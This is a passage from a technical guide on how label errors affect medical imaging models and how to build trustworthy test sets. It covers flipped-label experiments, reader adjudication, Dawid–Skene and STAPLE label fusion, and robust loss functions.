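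| Training labels flipped | AUC lost, CT-confirmed films | AUC lost, ChestX-ray14 | AUC lost, CheXpert |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 0.080 | −0.012 | −0.005 |
| 2% | 0.097 | −0.020 | 0.003 |
| 4% | 0.107 | −0.041 | 0.005 |
| 8% | 0.118 | 0.031 | 0.048 |
| 16% | 0.197 | 0.014 | 0.022 |
| 32% | 0.176 | 0.111 | 0.028 |

A minus sign means the AUC rose. The researchers report a statistically significant loss of AUC on their own films once they had added errors to 2% of the labels, but none on the public collections at up to 16%. They inferred that the public datasets only looked robust because they already contained many errors, so adding more made no visible difference.

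To check, they had doctors re-read some of the public films. Three physicians who were not radiologists each judged 100 films per collection as normal or abnormal, and agreed with 65% to 84% of the ChestX-ray14 labels and 61% to 77% of the CheXpert labels. A radiologist judged 200 films per collection twice, and agreed with about two thirds of the ChestX-ray14 labels and about four fifths of the CheXpert labels. Rafferty and Rajan later audited CheXpert and also found many wrong labels, so the claim that public labels are noisy is sound.

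The exact rates are less reliable. The radiologist's two readings of the CheXpert films reportedly matched on 56% of them, which cannot be right if both covered the same 200 films. The radiologist either accepted or rejected each label, and rejected 38 in the first reading and 46 in the second. Every mismatch includes one of these rejections, so the readings can differ on at most 84 films and must match on at least 58%.

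It is also doubtful that existing errors explain why the public datasets were insensitive to new ones. Suppose a quarter of the public labels were already wrong at random. Flipping 16% more would raise the noise rate to 33%, since some flips would correct wrong labels. By the rough calculation above, the team would then need 2.2 times as many cases as before. The figure is the same for a dataset that starts out clean, so existing errors do not make a network less sensitive to new ones. However, errors in the test labels can hide part of the damage. If a quarter of the test labels in each class are wrong at random, a true AUC loss of 0.10 appears as 0.05. The public test sets had the same kind of labels as the training sets, so some of the difference between the datasets probably comes from errors in the test labels.

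The steep drop on the CT-confirmed films is even less plausible. Flipping 1% of the labels changed at most about 125 films but lowered AUC by 0.08, while flipping another 7% lowered it by only 0.04 more. By the rough calculation, 2% noise should do about as much harm as losing 8% of the training films, which would rarely lower AUC by 0.097.

Chance differences between training runs are a more likely explanation. Networks trained from different random seeds end up with different accuracy, and the researchers seem to have trained only one network at each noise level. On ChestX-ray14 the AUC rose by 0.041 after they flipped 4% of the labels, which suggests how much it can vary by chance. Every loss in the table is also measured against the same single run on unflipped labels. If that run happened to do unusually well on the CT-confirmed films, all six losses in the column would be too large.

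The published significance tests are inconclusive because they account for chance in the choice of test films but not in training. They also contain errors. On CheXpert, a loss of 0.048 is given a p-value of 0.86, while a smaller loss of 0.028 is given one below 0.001. The researchers acknowledge that 20 epochs from a random starting point seemed too few at some noise levels, and they recommend repeated training. Their experiment is best read as an early warning about public labels, and the 2% threshold should not guide a team's decisions.

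### Repeated runs and pretrained networks

Later experiments that repeated each run show a more gradual decline. Hibi, Zhu and Tyrrell (2023), in *Can Machine Learning Be Better than Biased Readers?*, trained a smaller network on only 1,000 chest X-rays of children, half with pneumonia, and repeated each setting five times. AUC fell by about 0.004 for each percentage point of random label errors. At that rate, 2% wrong labels would lower AUC by less than 0.01, about a tenth of the 2020 figure, although the training set was far smaller. At 25%, the loss is about 0.11, large enough to matter clinically.

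Keeping a pretrained network fixed and training only a small classifier can reduce the accuracy lost to label errors. *LiLAW* (2025) tested this on everyday photographs in 100 classes. With half of the labels wrong, accuracy fell from 81% to 75% when only a single layer was trainable, and from 75% to 46% when the whole pretrained network was trainable. A fixed network has fewer adjustable parameters with which to memorise errors. With the whole network trainable, the label errors also raised the standard deviation over five runs from 1 to 8 percentage points, which is another reason to distrust single runs on noisy labels.

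Li and Wang found much less protection on 25,331 skin images with eight diagnoses. Over five runs, they measured balanced accuracy, which is the share of images the model classifies correctly within each diagnosis, averaged across the diagnoses.

| Training labels changed | Balanced accuracy, changed at random | Balanced accuracy, changed to a similar-looking diagnosis |
|---|---|---|
| None | 68.4% | 68.4% |
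| 10% | 58.3% | 63.8% |
| 20% | 53.9% | 61.2% |
| 30% | 48.8% | 55.9% |
| 40% | 45.4% | 53.6% |

The most likely reason for the ten-point drop at 10% noise is that some diagnoses are rare. The collection has 12,875 ordinary moles but only 239 dermatofibromas (harmless skin nodules). If 10% of labels change at random, spread evenly over the other seven diagnoses, about 360 images of other conditions get the label "dermatofibroma", while only about 215 real dermatofibromas keep it. More than 60% of the images with that label are then wrong. Training also gave rare diagnoses extra weight in the loss function, which amplified these errors. Changing labels only to similar diagnoses, such as melanoma to ordinary mole, probably put fewer wrong images into the rare classes, which would explain why it did less harm. The photographs in the *LiLAW* test came from a collection without such rare classes.

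Enough random label errors can ruin a model even when the dataset is large. In *GreenRFM*, Li, Ming and colleagues (2026) trained a network on CT scans with labels that a language model had extracted from the reports. Flipping 40% of the labels at random cut the AUC from 0.856 to 0.529, close to guessing. When they changed only the labels marked "uncertain", the AUC was 0.828 if they counted them all as negative and 0.770 if they assigned them at random. This second test probably altered fewer labels, which may explain part of the gap. On another CT collection, the same kind of network reached an AUC of 0.874 with extracted labels and 0.858 with curated ones, so the language model's own errors did no measurable harm there.

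Long training makes any of these losses worse, as it did for Baygorrea and Gomes's digit network. Hibi and colleagues stopped training only when accuracy on the training labels had stopped improving, by which time the network had begun to memorise errors. A team can limit this by keeping the version that does best on the validation set. That works fairly well when validation errors are random, but if the validation labels contain the same consistent errors as the training labels, the team will choose the version that has learned those errors best.

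### One-sided errors move the cut-off

Clinicians and records often err mostly in one direction, for example by missing a disease more often than inventing it. Suppose a patient has a true probability $p$ of disease. If a healthy patient has a probability $a$ of being recorded as ill and an ill patient has a probability $b$ of being recorded as healthy, the probability of a positive label is

$$q = a + (1-a-b)\,p$$

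A network trained on many such labels learns $q$ instead of $p$. As long as $a$ and $b$ are the same for everyone and add up to less than 1, a patient with a higher $p$ also has a higher $q$. The network still ranks patients correctly, so its AUC should drop very little if there is enough data.

The formula also explains why Hibi and colleagues found no significant difference in how fast AUC fell with random errors and with errors in one direction. With 25% random errors, $a$ and $b$ were both 0.25. To get the same number of errors in one direction, they mislabelled half of the normal films, so $a$ was 0.5 and $b$ was 0. In both cases $1-a-b$ was 0.5, so the labels separated ill from healthy children equally well.

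Label errors change the probabilities a model predicts, which affects any decision based on a fixed cut-off. If the records miss 40% of ill patients and invent no cases, then $q = 0.6p$, where $p$ is the true probability of illness and $q$ is the probability that the records show it. A model that raises an alarm when its output exceeds 50% will then do so only when the true probability exceeds 83%. Moving the cut-off solves this, but the team can set it correctly only if it knows the error rates or has a subset of clean labels.

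Yang and colleagues tested errors of this kind on COVID-19 records. They relabelled 40% of the positive patients in the training set as negative and 0.5% of the negative ones as positive. AUC fell only from 0.884 to 0.856 at the hospital that supplied the data, and by at most 0.04 at the other sites. Specificity fell more, from 72% to 55%, with a cut-off meant to catch 85% of infections. That is about 1,250 more false alarms among the 7,195 uninfected visits in that hospital's test set. Part of the increase arose because the cut-off caught slightly more infections than before.

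Ding, Pereira and colleagues (2022), in *Impact of Label Noise on the Learning Based Models*, found a similar effect in models trained to judge whether 30-second recordings from a pulse sensor were clean enough to use. After they flipped 10% of the labels, the predicted probabilities for undisturbed recordings spread over a wide range. Deep networks lost less accuracy than two older kinds of model, one of which lost as much as 30%. For the same number of flipped labels, up to 10,000, errors in one direction did more harm than random errors, and labeling bad recordings as good did more harm than the reverse. The researchers suggest that bad examples easily spoil the strict definition of a good recording.

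### When a model beats its readers and when it copies them

A model can be more accurate than the people who labelled its training data, because it learns the most common label for each kind of case. Suppose five radiologists each label a fifth of a set of X-rays, and one of them always calls faint pneumonia normal. Four fifths of the faint cases still have the right label, so the model learns to call them pneumonia, including those that radiologist would get wrong. If three of the five make the same mistake, 60% of the faint cases are labelled normal, and the model learns to call them normal.

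Hibi and colleagues trained a network with an added loss term that discourages memorising, and it mostly scored higher than the simulated readers whose errors it had learned from. But they warn that if all readers share a bias, the model will be accurate but biased, and only an external test set can reveal the bias.

The example with five radiologists also assumes that the network cannot tell which radiologist labelled a film. If the fifth radiologist works at a different hospital, whose scanner leaves a recognisable trace in the image, the network can learn to call faint pneumonia normal only in films from that hospital. Randomly assigning films to radiologists before labelling prevents this.

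### Errors that differ between patient groups

Underdiagnosis often affects some patients more than others. Studies have found, for example, that doctors are more likely to miss cardiovascular disease in women than in men. The invented figures below show what happens to a man and a woman with the same test results and risk.

| | Man | Woman |
|---|---|---|
| True probability of heart disease | 80% | 80% |
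| Share of ill patients whom the records identify | 90% | 60% |
| Probability of a positive label | 72% | 48% |
| Model's answer with a cut-off of 50% | Disease | No disease |

The model also ranks patients wrongly. A man with a true probability of 60% gets a score of 54%, above the woman's 48%, although she is more likely to be ill. One cut-off for everyone cannot correct this. Leaving sex out of the data may not help either, because networks can recognise it from a chest X-ray.

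A test set drawn from the same records hides the problem because its labels have the same kind of errors. Of 100 women like the one in the table, 80 are ill but only 48 have a positive label. The model answers "no disease" for all of them, so 52 of its answers match the labels, but only 20 are correct.

Petersen, Holm and colleagues (2023), in *The path toward equal performance in medical machine learning*, contrast this with errors that are random within a group. They cite evidence that labels in standard chest X-ray collections are noisiest for the oldest patients. If those errors are random, the model needs more data from older patients but can still learn the right boundary between ill and healthy. A noisy test set will then make the model look worse for older patients than it is, whereas underdiagnosis makes it look better than it is. A team that sees a gap in test accuracy between groups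 therefore cannot tell whether the model or the labels caused it without checking the labels in each group.

The same bias can arise when a label accurately records the wrong quantity. Petersen and colleagues describe a commercial risk model that used past healthcare costs as a stand-in for healthcare needs. Because racial groups differed in their access to care, equally ill patients from different groups had different costs, and the model's risk estimates were severely biased.

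Tjandra and Wiens (2023, *Leveraging an Alignment Set in Tackling Instance-Dependent Label Noise*) tested how models perform when label noise depends on the patient's characteristics and is higher in a minority group. They measured AUC and a fairness score that compares true and false positive rates between groups across all cut-offs. On simulated data, they held the majority's noise rate at 20% and raised the minority's from 20% to 90%. Most methods performed similarly until the minority's rate passed 40%. Above that, many got worse, and their fairness scores fell more than when the noise rose equally in both groups.

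The researchers also used real intensive-care records, with race as the group and respiratory failure or shock as the outcome. They flipped 20% of the labels of white patients and 40% of those of non-white patients, choosing the patients by a formula based on their records. Only 4.4% of the non-white patients had respiratory failure, so flipping 40% of their labels produces roughly 38 false positives in every 100 patients and leaves fewer than 3 correct positives. The experiment is a severe test of noise that differs between groups, but it does not imitate underdiagnosis and gives little idea of how much harm missed diagnoses do.

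Tjandra and Wiens also warn that removing suspect cases can worsen the imbalance. In the heart disease example, the records miss 10 of every 100 ill men and 40 of every 100 ill women. Deleting every mislabeled case would leave 90 ill men and 60 ill women to learn from, while correcting the labels would keep all 100 of each.

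## How to build a test set whose labels can be trusted

Random errors in training labels partly cancel out when there are enough cases, but errors in test labels distort the published score. A larger test set makes that score more precise without correcting the distortion. *AI Deployment* (2024) likewise says that in radiology, training can tolerate noise but test data must be of very high quality.

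### How reference errors change a score

Suppose a model with 95% sensitivity and 95% specificity is tested on 10,000 patients, of whom 1,000 are ill. The reference standard has 85% sensitivity and 97% specificity, and its errors are independent of the model's. It labels 850 of the ill patients and 270 of the healthy ones as ill. The model flags 95% of the 850 and 5% of the 270, or 821 of the 1,120 patients labeled ill, so its measured sensitivity is 73%. The same calculation for the patients labeled healthy gives a measured specificity of 93.5%.

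Most of the apparent misses are not misses at all. Of the 299 patients whom the model seems to have overlooked, about 257 are healthy people whom it correctly cleared. Even a perfect model would score only 76% for sensitivity on this test set. In general, the measured sensitivity is

$$\frac{\pi\, s_r\, s + (1-\pi)(1-c_r)(1-c)}{\pi\, s_r + (1-\pi)(1-c_r)}$$

where $\pi$ is the share of patients who are ill, $s$ and $c$ are the model's true sensitivity and specificity, and $s_r$ and $c_r$ are those of the reference. A team that knows $\pi$, $s_r$ and $c_r$ can solve this equation, together with the matching one for specificity, to recover the model's true figures. It needs to know them precisely, though. If the reference's specificity were 98% instead of 97%, the measured sensitivity would be 79%.

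It is a strong assumption that a model's errors are independent of the reference's, and shared errors move the score in the opposite direction. If a second model has the same accuracy as the reference, with 85% sensitivity and 97% specificity, its score depends on how many of its errors fall on the same patients as the reference's.

| Share of the model's errors that the reference also makes | Measured sensitivity | Measured specificity |
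|---|---|---|
| Only what chance produces | 65% | 95.6% |
| Half | 81% | 97.6% |
| Three quarters | 91% | 98.8% |
| All | 100% | 100% |

If the test labels come from the same labeller as the training labels, a model that copies that labeller perfectly would score 100% and beat the better model, which scores 73%. This matters because researchers often test chest X-ray models only on the automated labels of the dataset that supplied the training images, as Rafferty and Rajan point out.

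A model's errors can overlap with errors in the test labels even when the people who labelled the test set had nothing to do with the training data. In *Hierarchical Analysis of Visual COVID-19 Features from Chest Radiographs* (2021), three clinicians labelled a separate test set of 400 images, and the model made more errors on images where the clinicians disagreed. A team that knows only that its test labels contain errors therefore cannot tell whether its model's score is too low or too high.

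Only the test and validation labels need this much care, so a team can spend its experts' time on them. In Health Imaging's *Publicly available imaging datasets may not be as reliable as radiologists think*, the radiologist Luke Oakden-Rayner recommends a smaller second dataset purely for testing, ideally one that experts have reviewed by eye. Google Research's *Developing Deep Learning Models for Chest X-rays with Adjudicated Image Labels* describes this arrangement. Software labelled more than 560,000 training images from their reports, and three radiologists reviewed every image in the final validation and test sets. Careful labels still contain some errors. *Evaluating Encoder and Decoder Models for Extended Clinical Concept Recognition* reports that 8 (4%) of 200 re-checked test cases from Japanese case reports needed a correction.

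### A stronger test: CT, biopsy or follow-up

The best reference uses information that the model does not see. The Korean study of flipped X-ray labels, for example, checked its films against CT scans. Histology is the usual reference for software that classifies polyps during endoscopy, according to *Machine learning in GI endoscopy*. Histology can still be wrong, because the tissue sample may miss the abnormal part and pathologists disagree, so an expert's judgement of the live image may sometimes be preferable. It also gives little information about where in the image a lesion lies, so teams that test localisation usually depend on manual annotations. *The problem with the ‘truth’* raises a similar worry about endometriosis, where surgical findings can be incomplete.

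Using a stronger test, such as CT, to confirm labels also changes who is in the test set, because doctors do not order it for everyone. Suppose 100 patients have pneumonia, 60 of them with obvious signs on X-ray and 40 with faint ones, and a model finds 57 of the obvious cases and 20 of the faint ones, for a sensitivity of 77%. If doctors order a CT for 90% of the obvious cases but only 30% of the faint ones, the CT-confirmed test set contains 54 obvious cases and 12 faint ones, and the model's expected sensitivity on it is 87%. If doctors mainly scan patients whose X-rays are unclear, the measured sensitivity is too low instead. A team can avoid this bias by using follow-up to label the patients who had no scan, or by scanning a random sample of them, but the extra scans are expensive and sometimes unethical.

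### Adjudication, majority vote or a single reader

Without a stronger test, a team has to rely on people reading the same images the model receives. Using one reader per image takes the least work, and *Key Technology Considerations in Developing and Deploying Machine Learning Models* describes it as the general practice. A majority vote needs three readings per image. *Deep learning for chest radiograph diagnosis* used the majority vote of three specialist chest radiologists on 420 films. Adjudication adds a discussion of the images the readers disagree on.

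*Grader variability and the importance of reference standards for evaluating machine learning* (Krause, Gulshan and colleagues, 2017) compared the three options on photographs of the retina. Three retina specialists graded diabetic eye disease on a five-step scale, first alone and then in discussion until they agreed. Their consensus put 210 of 1,813 photographs at "moderate" or worse. Working alone, the specialists found 74% to 82% of these, and their majority vote found 88%. The vote missed 25 photographs and graded 22 of those as showing no disease. These figures are biased in the specialists' favor because the same specialists set the consensus. Three ophthalmologists outside the panel found 75% to 76% each, and 84% by majority vote.

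Missed microaneurysms, tiny bulges in the blood vessels, were the largest cause of disagreement between the ophthalmologists' vote and the consensus, accounting for 36% of the 193 differences. A vote misses a lesion that two of three readers overlooked, but in a discussion the third reader can point it out. The discussions also made the specialists define the boundaries between grades more exactly. They said afterwards that they had been more precise than in everyday practice, so adjudicated labels may be stricter than the grading in the clinic where the model will be used.

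The choice of reference also affected how much improvement Krause and colleagues measured when they raised the image resolution. The AUC for mild or worse disease rose by only about 0.01 with majority grades as the reference, but from 0.952 to 0.984 with consensus grades. Presumably the extra resolution helped the model detect the tiny lesions that the majority grades had left out. They adjudicated only 3,737 images for the validation set, equal to 0.22% of the number of training images, and credit the adjudicated grades with a substantial improvement in the model. The new model also had more training data and a different architecture, so it is unknown how much of the improvement came from the adjudicated grades.

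One panel cannot show whether another panel would reach the same consensus, so *Improving reference standards for validation of AI-based radiography* (Duggan, Reicher and colleagues, 2021) used two separate groups of radiologists. For each of 1,100 chest X-rays from India, three radiologists from each group read the film alone, then discussed disagreements within their group through anonymous written comments. Two rounds of discussion settled 88% of the disagreements. The table shows agreement between the two groups, measured by Krippendorff's alpha, which is interpreted like kappa.

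| Finding | One reader from each group | Majority of three | Positive if any of three says so | After discussion |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Airspace opacity (white patch in the lung) | 0.44 | 0.62 | 0.43 | 0.61 |
| Enlarged heart | 0.51 | 0.66 | 0.63 | 0.68 |
| Fluid in the lungs, moderate or worse | 0.23 | 0.30 | 0.28 | 0.44 |
| Fracture | 0.51 | 0.64 | 0.75 | 0.74 |
| Nodule | 0.18 | 0.37 | 0.28 | 0.33 |
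| Pneumothorax | 0.37 | 0.51 | 0.55 | 0.51 |

The best way to settle disagreements between readers depends on why they disagree. Fractures are easy to overlook but hard to dispute once someone has pointed them out, so counting a fracture if any reader reported one worked as well as discussion and took much less effort. With fluid in the lungs, readers disagree about how much is enough to count, and discussion helped. Discussion did not help with nodules, because one group of readers answered "possible" more often than the other. Duggan and colleagues suggest that a majority vote may be enough for nodules and for naming the type of opacity, but that a team may need a different kind of scan instead.

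Adjudication reduces disagreement within a panel much more than between panels. Two panels in Duggan and colleagues' study discussed a possible pneumothorax at the top of the left lung in the same film and reached opposite conclusions. The study had no CT scans to show which panel was right. Elangovan, Xu and colleagues (2026), in *The Illusion of AI Expertise Under Uncertainty*, argue for the same reason that an adjudicator's decision is one more expert opinion.

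Extra discussion does not always make much difference. *A completely annotated whole slide image dataset of canine breast cancer* settled disagreements about dividing cells both by consensus between the original pathologists and by a third pathologist's casting vote. The consensus labels contained 30 more dividing cells (0.22%), and the detection model's F1 score was 0.790 with one set of labels and 0.791 with the other. A team can check with little work whether discussion would change its labels much, by adjudicating a hundred or so disputed cases and counting how many labels change. However, voting can erase a minority's useful judgement, as it may have done with the 11 intensive-care consultants.

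### How far the "truth" moves with the panel

Papers rarely report how much their scores depend on which experts labelled the test set. Abdalla and Fine (2023), in *Hurdles to Artificial Intelligence Deployment*, measured this with CheXpert's test set, in which eight radiologists had each labelled 500 images for 14 classes. They repeatedly drew five of the eight at random, took the majority vote as the "gold" label, and compared the resulting labels. A description of the data, *CheXpert chest radiograph test annotations* (Irvin, Rajpurkar and Ko, 2019), lists agreement above 90% for pneumothorax and support devices but low agreement for pneumonia and consolidation. Any two panels of five drawn from eight people share at least two members, so panels with no members in common would probably agree less.

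Abdalla and Fine also found that the classes differ between CheXpert, ChestX-ray14 and a commercial classifier. A team that borrows another hospital's test set therefore has to compare the class definitions first.

The panel matters even more when readers have to find lesions as well as classify them. *Assessment of radiologist performance in the detection of lung nodules* used different panels of two or three radiologists, drawn from the same four experienced readers, to define the true nodules on the same CT scans. The number of "true" nodules ranged from 15 to 89. The average sensitivity of the radiologists left off the panel ranged from 51% to 83%, depending on how the panel's marks were combined. A model with a sensitivity of 70% could look better or worse than a radiologist on these scans because of the panel alone.

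The Lung Image Database Consortium, which built a public collection of CT scans, reduced simple oversights without requiring its radiologists to agree. In *The Lung Image Database Consortium (LIDC)*, four radiologists first independently marked nodules on 100 scans. Each then read the scans again with all four sets of marks visible and could add to or edit their own. Most of the disagreement left after the second reading is disagreement the readers stand by.

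### Weighting readers: Dawid–Skene and STAPLE

The Dawid–Skene method, introduced in section 3 for crowdsourced labels, can also weight clinicians by their estimated reliability. In the invented example below, three radiologists label the same 1,000 films, of which 250 show pneumonia. Radiologist A has a sensitivity of 90% and a specificity of 97%, while B and C each have a sensitivity of 60% and a specificity of 80%. The team doesn't know these rates or how many films show pneumonia.

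| Who marks pneumonia | Films | Majority vote | Probability of pneumonia, round 1 | Round 2 | Final |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| All three | 82 | Yes | 99% | 98% | 99% |
| A and one other | 116 | Yes | 84% | 82% | 93% |
| B and C, not A | 38 | Yes | 54% | 44% | 24% |
| A alone | 52 | No | 25% | 32% | 69% |
| B alone or C alone | 244 | No | 7% | 7% | 5% |
| Nobody | 468 | No | 0.5% | 0.8% | 0.9% |

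The method first treats the majority vote as the truth, which gives 236 films with pneumonia. Measured against that vote, A has a sensitivity of 84%, and B and C each have 75%. The round 1 column shows the probabilities of pneumonia calculated from these rates. Films that B and C marked as pneumonia but A did not have a probability of only 54%. The method then replaces the majority vote with these probabilities, so that a film at 25% counts as a quarter of a pneumonia case, and scores the radiologists again. The sensitivity of B and C drops to 69%, which gives A's answers more weight in round 2. After many rounds the numbers stop changing, and the estimates match the radiologists' true sensitivity and specificity.

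The majority vote mislabels 90 of the 1,000 films. Applying a 50% cut-off to the final probabilities mislabels 50. The resulting labels match A's on every film, although the method's input did not identify A as the best reader.

This works only because the radiologists make their errors independently. Suppose C trained under B and always gives B's answer. B and C then outvote A on every disputed film, so the method estimates that both are right 100% of the time. It gives A, the best of the three, a sensitivity of 47%. The resulting labels are B's answers, 250 of which are wrong. Further calculation can't fix this, because the data look exactly as they would if B and C were perfect.

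*The Future AI in Healthcare* (2020) observes that annotators are rarely fully independent, because they went to similar schools or learned from the same expert. It also estimates that a label typically needs 20 to 50 annotations before its uncertainty is acceptable, far more than most clinical teams can afford. Choosing annotators from different hospitals makes them more independent, but only checking some of the cases with a stronger test can reveal the errors they still share.

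STAPLE (Simultaneous Truth and Performance Level Estimation) applies the same idea to outlines. According to *A Survey on Deep Learning for Skin Lesion Segmentation* (2022), it estimates a probable true outline by weighting each annotator's outline by that annotator's estimated sensitivity and specificity. Each pixel takes the place of a film, and the annotator labels it "inside" or "outside". The method alternates between estimating the outline and estimating the annotators' accuracy until both estimates stop changing. The result is a probability for each pixel, which a team usually thresholds at 50%.

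STAPLE fails in the same way as Dawid–Skene when annotators share a habit, such as drawing every tumour a little too wide. The amount of background in the image can also change STAPLE's result. Suppose five annotators each mark 80% of a lesion's 1,000 pixels, plus 100 pixels outside it. If the image is cropped to leave only 1,000 background pixels, each annotator has a specificity of 90%, and a pixel that two of the five marked has a 41% probability of belonging to the lesion. With a million background pixels, specificity rises to 99.99% and the probability to 99.8%. Teams using STAPLE should therefore crop every image in the same way and look at the fused outlines before trusting them.

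The quality of a fused outline also depends on the task. Bujotzek, Bounias and colleagues (2026), in *Federated Medical Image Segmentation under Real-World Label Noise*, assembled six collections with real annotation errors and took the clean reference from a majority vote in three, from STAPLE in two and from expert outlines in one. Annotators agreed closely with each other and with the consensus on structures in retinal photographs and tumours in mice, but less on lung nodules, particularly at the edges. Merging labels is harder still in prostate cancer grading, where several experts may both outline and grade the same tissue. Foucart, Debeir and Decaestecker, in *Processing multi-expert annotations in digital pathology*, analysed a public competition on this task and concluded that how the experts' labels are merged may affect both the results and the conclusions.

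### Scoring a model when there is no single truth

When experts disagree about a case, any single label for it is partly arbitrary. Elangovan and colleagues show how this limits the score an expert can get. If three of five radiologists agree on a film, another radiologist will probably match their majority about 60% of the time. On 100 such films, that radiologist has about a 1 in 60,000 chance of matching at least 80 labels. Coin tosses would match 50 on average, so the test can barely distinguish an expert from chance.

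They checked this on CheXpert's 500 test films by comparing three radiologists and several general-purpose AI models with the majority vote of five other radiologists. The effect was clear for support devices, such as tubes and pacemakers.

| Agreement among the five reference radiologists | Films | Accuracy of the three other radiologists | Accuracy of Gemini 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Three of five | 50 | 67% | 62% |
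| Four of five | 105 | 90% | 77% |
| All five | 345 | 98% | 72% |

The model was 5 points behind the radiologists on disputed films and 26 points behind on clear ones. For an enlarged heart, the model and the radiologists had almost equal F1 scores overall (0.66 and 0.68), but on films where all five reference radiologists agreed, the model scored 0.35 and the radiologists 0.70. The comparison on those 162 films is weak, because only about six of them showed an enlarged heart.

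Dermatology results are partly similar. Rikhye and colleagues (2024), in *Closing the AI generalization gap by adjusting for dermatology condition distribution differences*, counted an answer as correct if its top three diagnoses included the reference diagnosis. In the larger of their two datasets, the model scored 82% and dermatologists 92% when the reference panel was unanimous, but 63% and 62% when the panel disagreed completely. In the other dataset, the dermatologists stayed at least 11 points ahead at every level of panel agreement, so panel disagreement does not always hide a difference between the model and dermatologists.

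A team that has several readings per case can easily separate its results by how much the readers agreed. Keeping only the unanimous cases would be a mistake, because doctors are most likely to want help with the cases where readers disagree.

Stutz and colleagues score a model against many plausible versions of the truth. In one of their examples, six dermatologists each ranked the possible diagnoses for a skin lesion. A diagnosis gets 1 point for each first place, 1/2 for each second and 1/3 for each third. If tied diagnoses share a rank, haemangioma (a harmless growth of blood vessels) gets 3.5 points and melanoma 3.3. In a conventional test set, the label would be "haemangioma", and a model would be correct if its top three suggestions included haemangioma, even if they left out melanoma.

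The researchers turn the points into probabilities and then draw 1,000 slightly different versions of them. The most likely diagnosis in each draw serves as the truth for that draw. They score the model against every draw and report the average and the spread. For this lesion, a model that suggested haemangioma but not melanoma was right in 70% of the draws under one statistical method and 52% under another. A model that suggested both was right in at least 99%.

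Over the whole test set, at least a quarter of the images had a seriously uncertain top diagnosis, and a model's accuracy differed by up to 4 percentage points between the most and least favourable draws. Conventional scoring usually gave a higher accuracy than the average over draws. The four models also ranked differently when they had to match the two or three most likely diagnoses instead of only the first.

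The spread depends on a setting for how much to trust the dermatologists. No data can show the right value, so Stutz and colleagues report results over a range of settings. With complete trust, every draw is the same and the uncertainty disappears. The calculation also treats the dermatologists as independent, so the uncertainty comes out low when they all make the same mistake.

Ignoring disagreement among experts can also break a model's safety guarantees. Conformal prediction makes a model list enough diagnoses to include the right one at a chosen rate, and a team uses labelled cases to set the length of the list. *Conformal Prediction Under Ambiguous Ground Truth* (2023) reports that lists designed to cover 72% of skin diagnoses fell short by 10% on average when the researchers set the length with majority-vote labels and checked the lists against the experts' own opinions. Setting the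 length with labels drawn at random from those opinions removed the shortfall.

A team without a statistician can still score the model against the majority vote, the any-reader rule and each reader separately, and report the lowest and highest results. For outlines, *A Survey on Deep Learning for Skin Lesion Segmentation* recommends comparing the model's outlines with those of several experts where possible. A good model should agree with the experts at least as well as they agree with each other.

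When a model is compared with human readers, a reader whose own vote is part of the reference has an advantage over the model. With three readers, a team can avoid this by scoring the first reader and the model against the other two, then repeating this for the second and third readers. *Benchmarking Off-the-Shelf Multimodal AI Models Against Dermatologists on Patient-Captured Skin Images* (2026) tried this with a public collection of skin photographs. All three dermatologists had judged 318 cases to be gradable, but the researchers had to reconstruct which diagnoses came from which dermatologist, and could do so for only 78. Those 78 cases had more possible diagnoses and lower confidence than the 240 left out, so the test set became harder as well as smaller. Storing each reader's answers separately would have kept all 318 cases.

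## How noise-handling methods work

Noise-handling methods try to limit the damage from errors in training labels when nobody has time to re-read them all. Ma and colleagues sort ten of these methods into four groups: methods that estimate the transition matrix, methods that discourage memorising, sample selection, and semi-supervised methods, which discard suspect labels but keep the images. Each method relies on an assumption about where the errors are, and can do harm when that assumption is wrong.

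### Robust losses

Under cross-entropy, a label has more influence on training the more it contradicts the network's prediction, which leads the network to memorise wrong labels. For example, if a chest X-ray is recorded as "no pneumonia" but the network gives pneumonia a 99% probability, the recorded label has a probability $p$ of 0.01 and therefore a strong influence. Robust losses reduce this influence.

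Mean absolute error adds up the gaps between the predicted probabilities and the label, which equals $2(1-p)$, where $p$ is the probability the network gives the recorded label. *Robust Loss Functions under Label Noise for Deep Neural Networks* (2017) proposed it as a replacement for cross-entropy. The table compares it with two later losses on a film where the network is undecided and on the film where it confidently contradicts the recorded label. The pull is how strongly the film moves the network's score towards the recorded label.

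| Loss | Formula | Loss at p = 0.5 | Loss at p = 0.01 | Pull at p = 0.5 | Pull at p = 0.01 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cross-entropy | −log p | 0.69 | 4.61 | 0.50 | 0.99 |
| Mean absolute error | 2(1 − p) | 1.00 | 1.98 | 0.50 | 0.02 |
| Generalised cross-entropy | (1 − p^0.7) / 0.7 | 0.55 | 1.37 | 0.31 | 0.04 |
| Symmetric cross-entropy | −0.1 log p + 6(1 − p) | 3.07 | 6.40 | 1.55 | 0.16 |

The overall scale of a loss matters little, so the values are best compared within each row. Under cross-entropy, a film whose label contradicts the model's prediction has twice the pull of a film the model is undecided about. It has a tenth of the pull or less under symmetric cross-entropy, and almost none under mean absolute error.

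In the earlier example of 100 similar films, at a predicted probability of 0.95, the 10 wrong labels pulled on the network with a total force of 9.5, compared with 4.5 for the 90 correct ones. Under mean absolute error, every film pulls with a force of 0.095, so the correct labels total 8.55 and the wrong ones 0.95. The correct labels have the stronger total pull at every predicted probability, so training does little to make the network memorise the wrong ones.

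The mathematical argument for mean absolute error rests on a symmetry. For two classes, the loss for one label and the loss for the opposite label always add up to 2. If a share $\epsilon$ of labels flips at random, the average loss changes from $R$ to

$$(1-\epsilon)R + \epsilon(2-R) = (1-2\epsilon)R + 2\epsilon$$

A loss is symmetric if its values for the two possible labels always add up to the same constant. If labels are flipped at random with probability $\epsilon$ below one half, the model with the lowest symmetric loss on the noisy labels also has the lowest loss on clean labels. Cross-entropy is not symmetric. Its two values add up to 1.39 for an undecided network and 4.62 for one that is 99% sure, so random flips penalise confident predictions even when they are right. *Symmetrization of Loss Functions for Robust Training of Neural Networks* (2026) gives a general method for making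 other losses symmetric.

When label errors depend on the class, the guarantee for mean absolute error holds only if a model could reach zero loss on the clean labels, which is impossible if some films don't show enough to determine the label. Mean absolute error also makes the network's outputs less useful as probabilities. If 70% of similar films truly show pneumonia, cross-entropy leads the network towards an output of 0.7, whereas mean absolute error pushes it towards 1.

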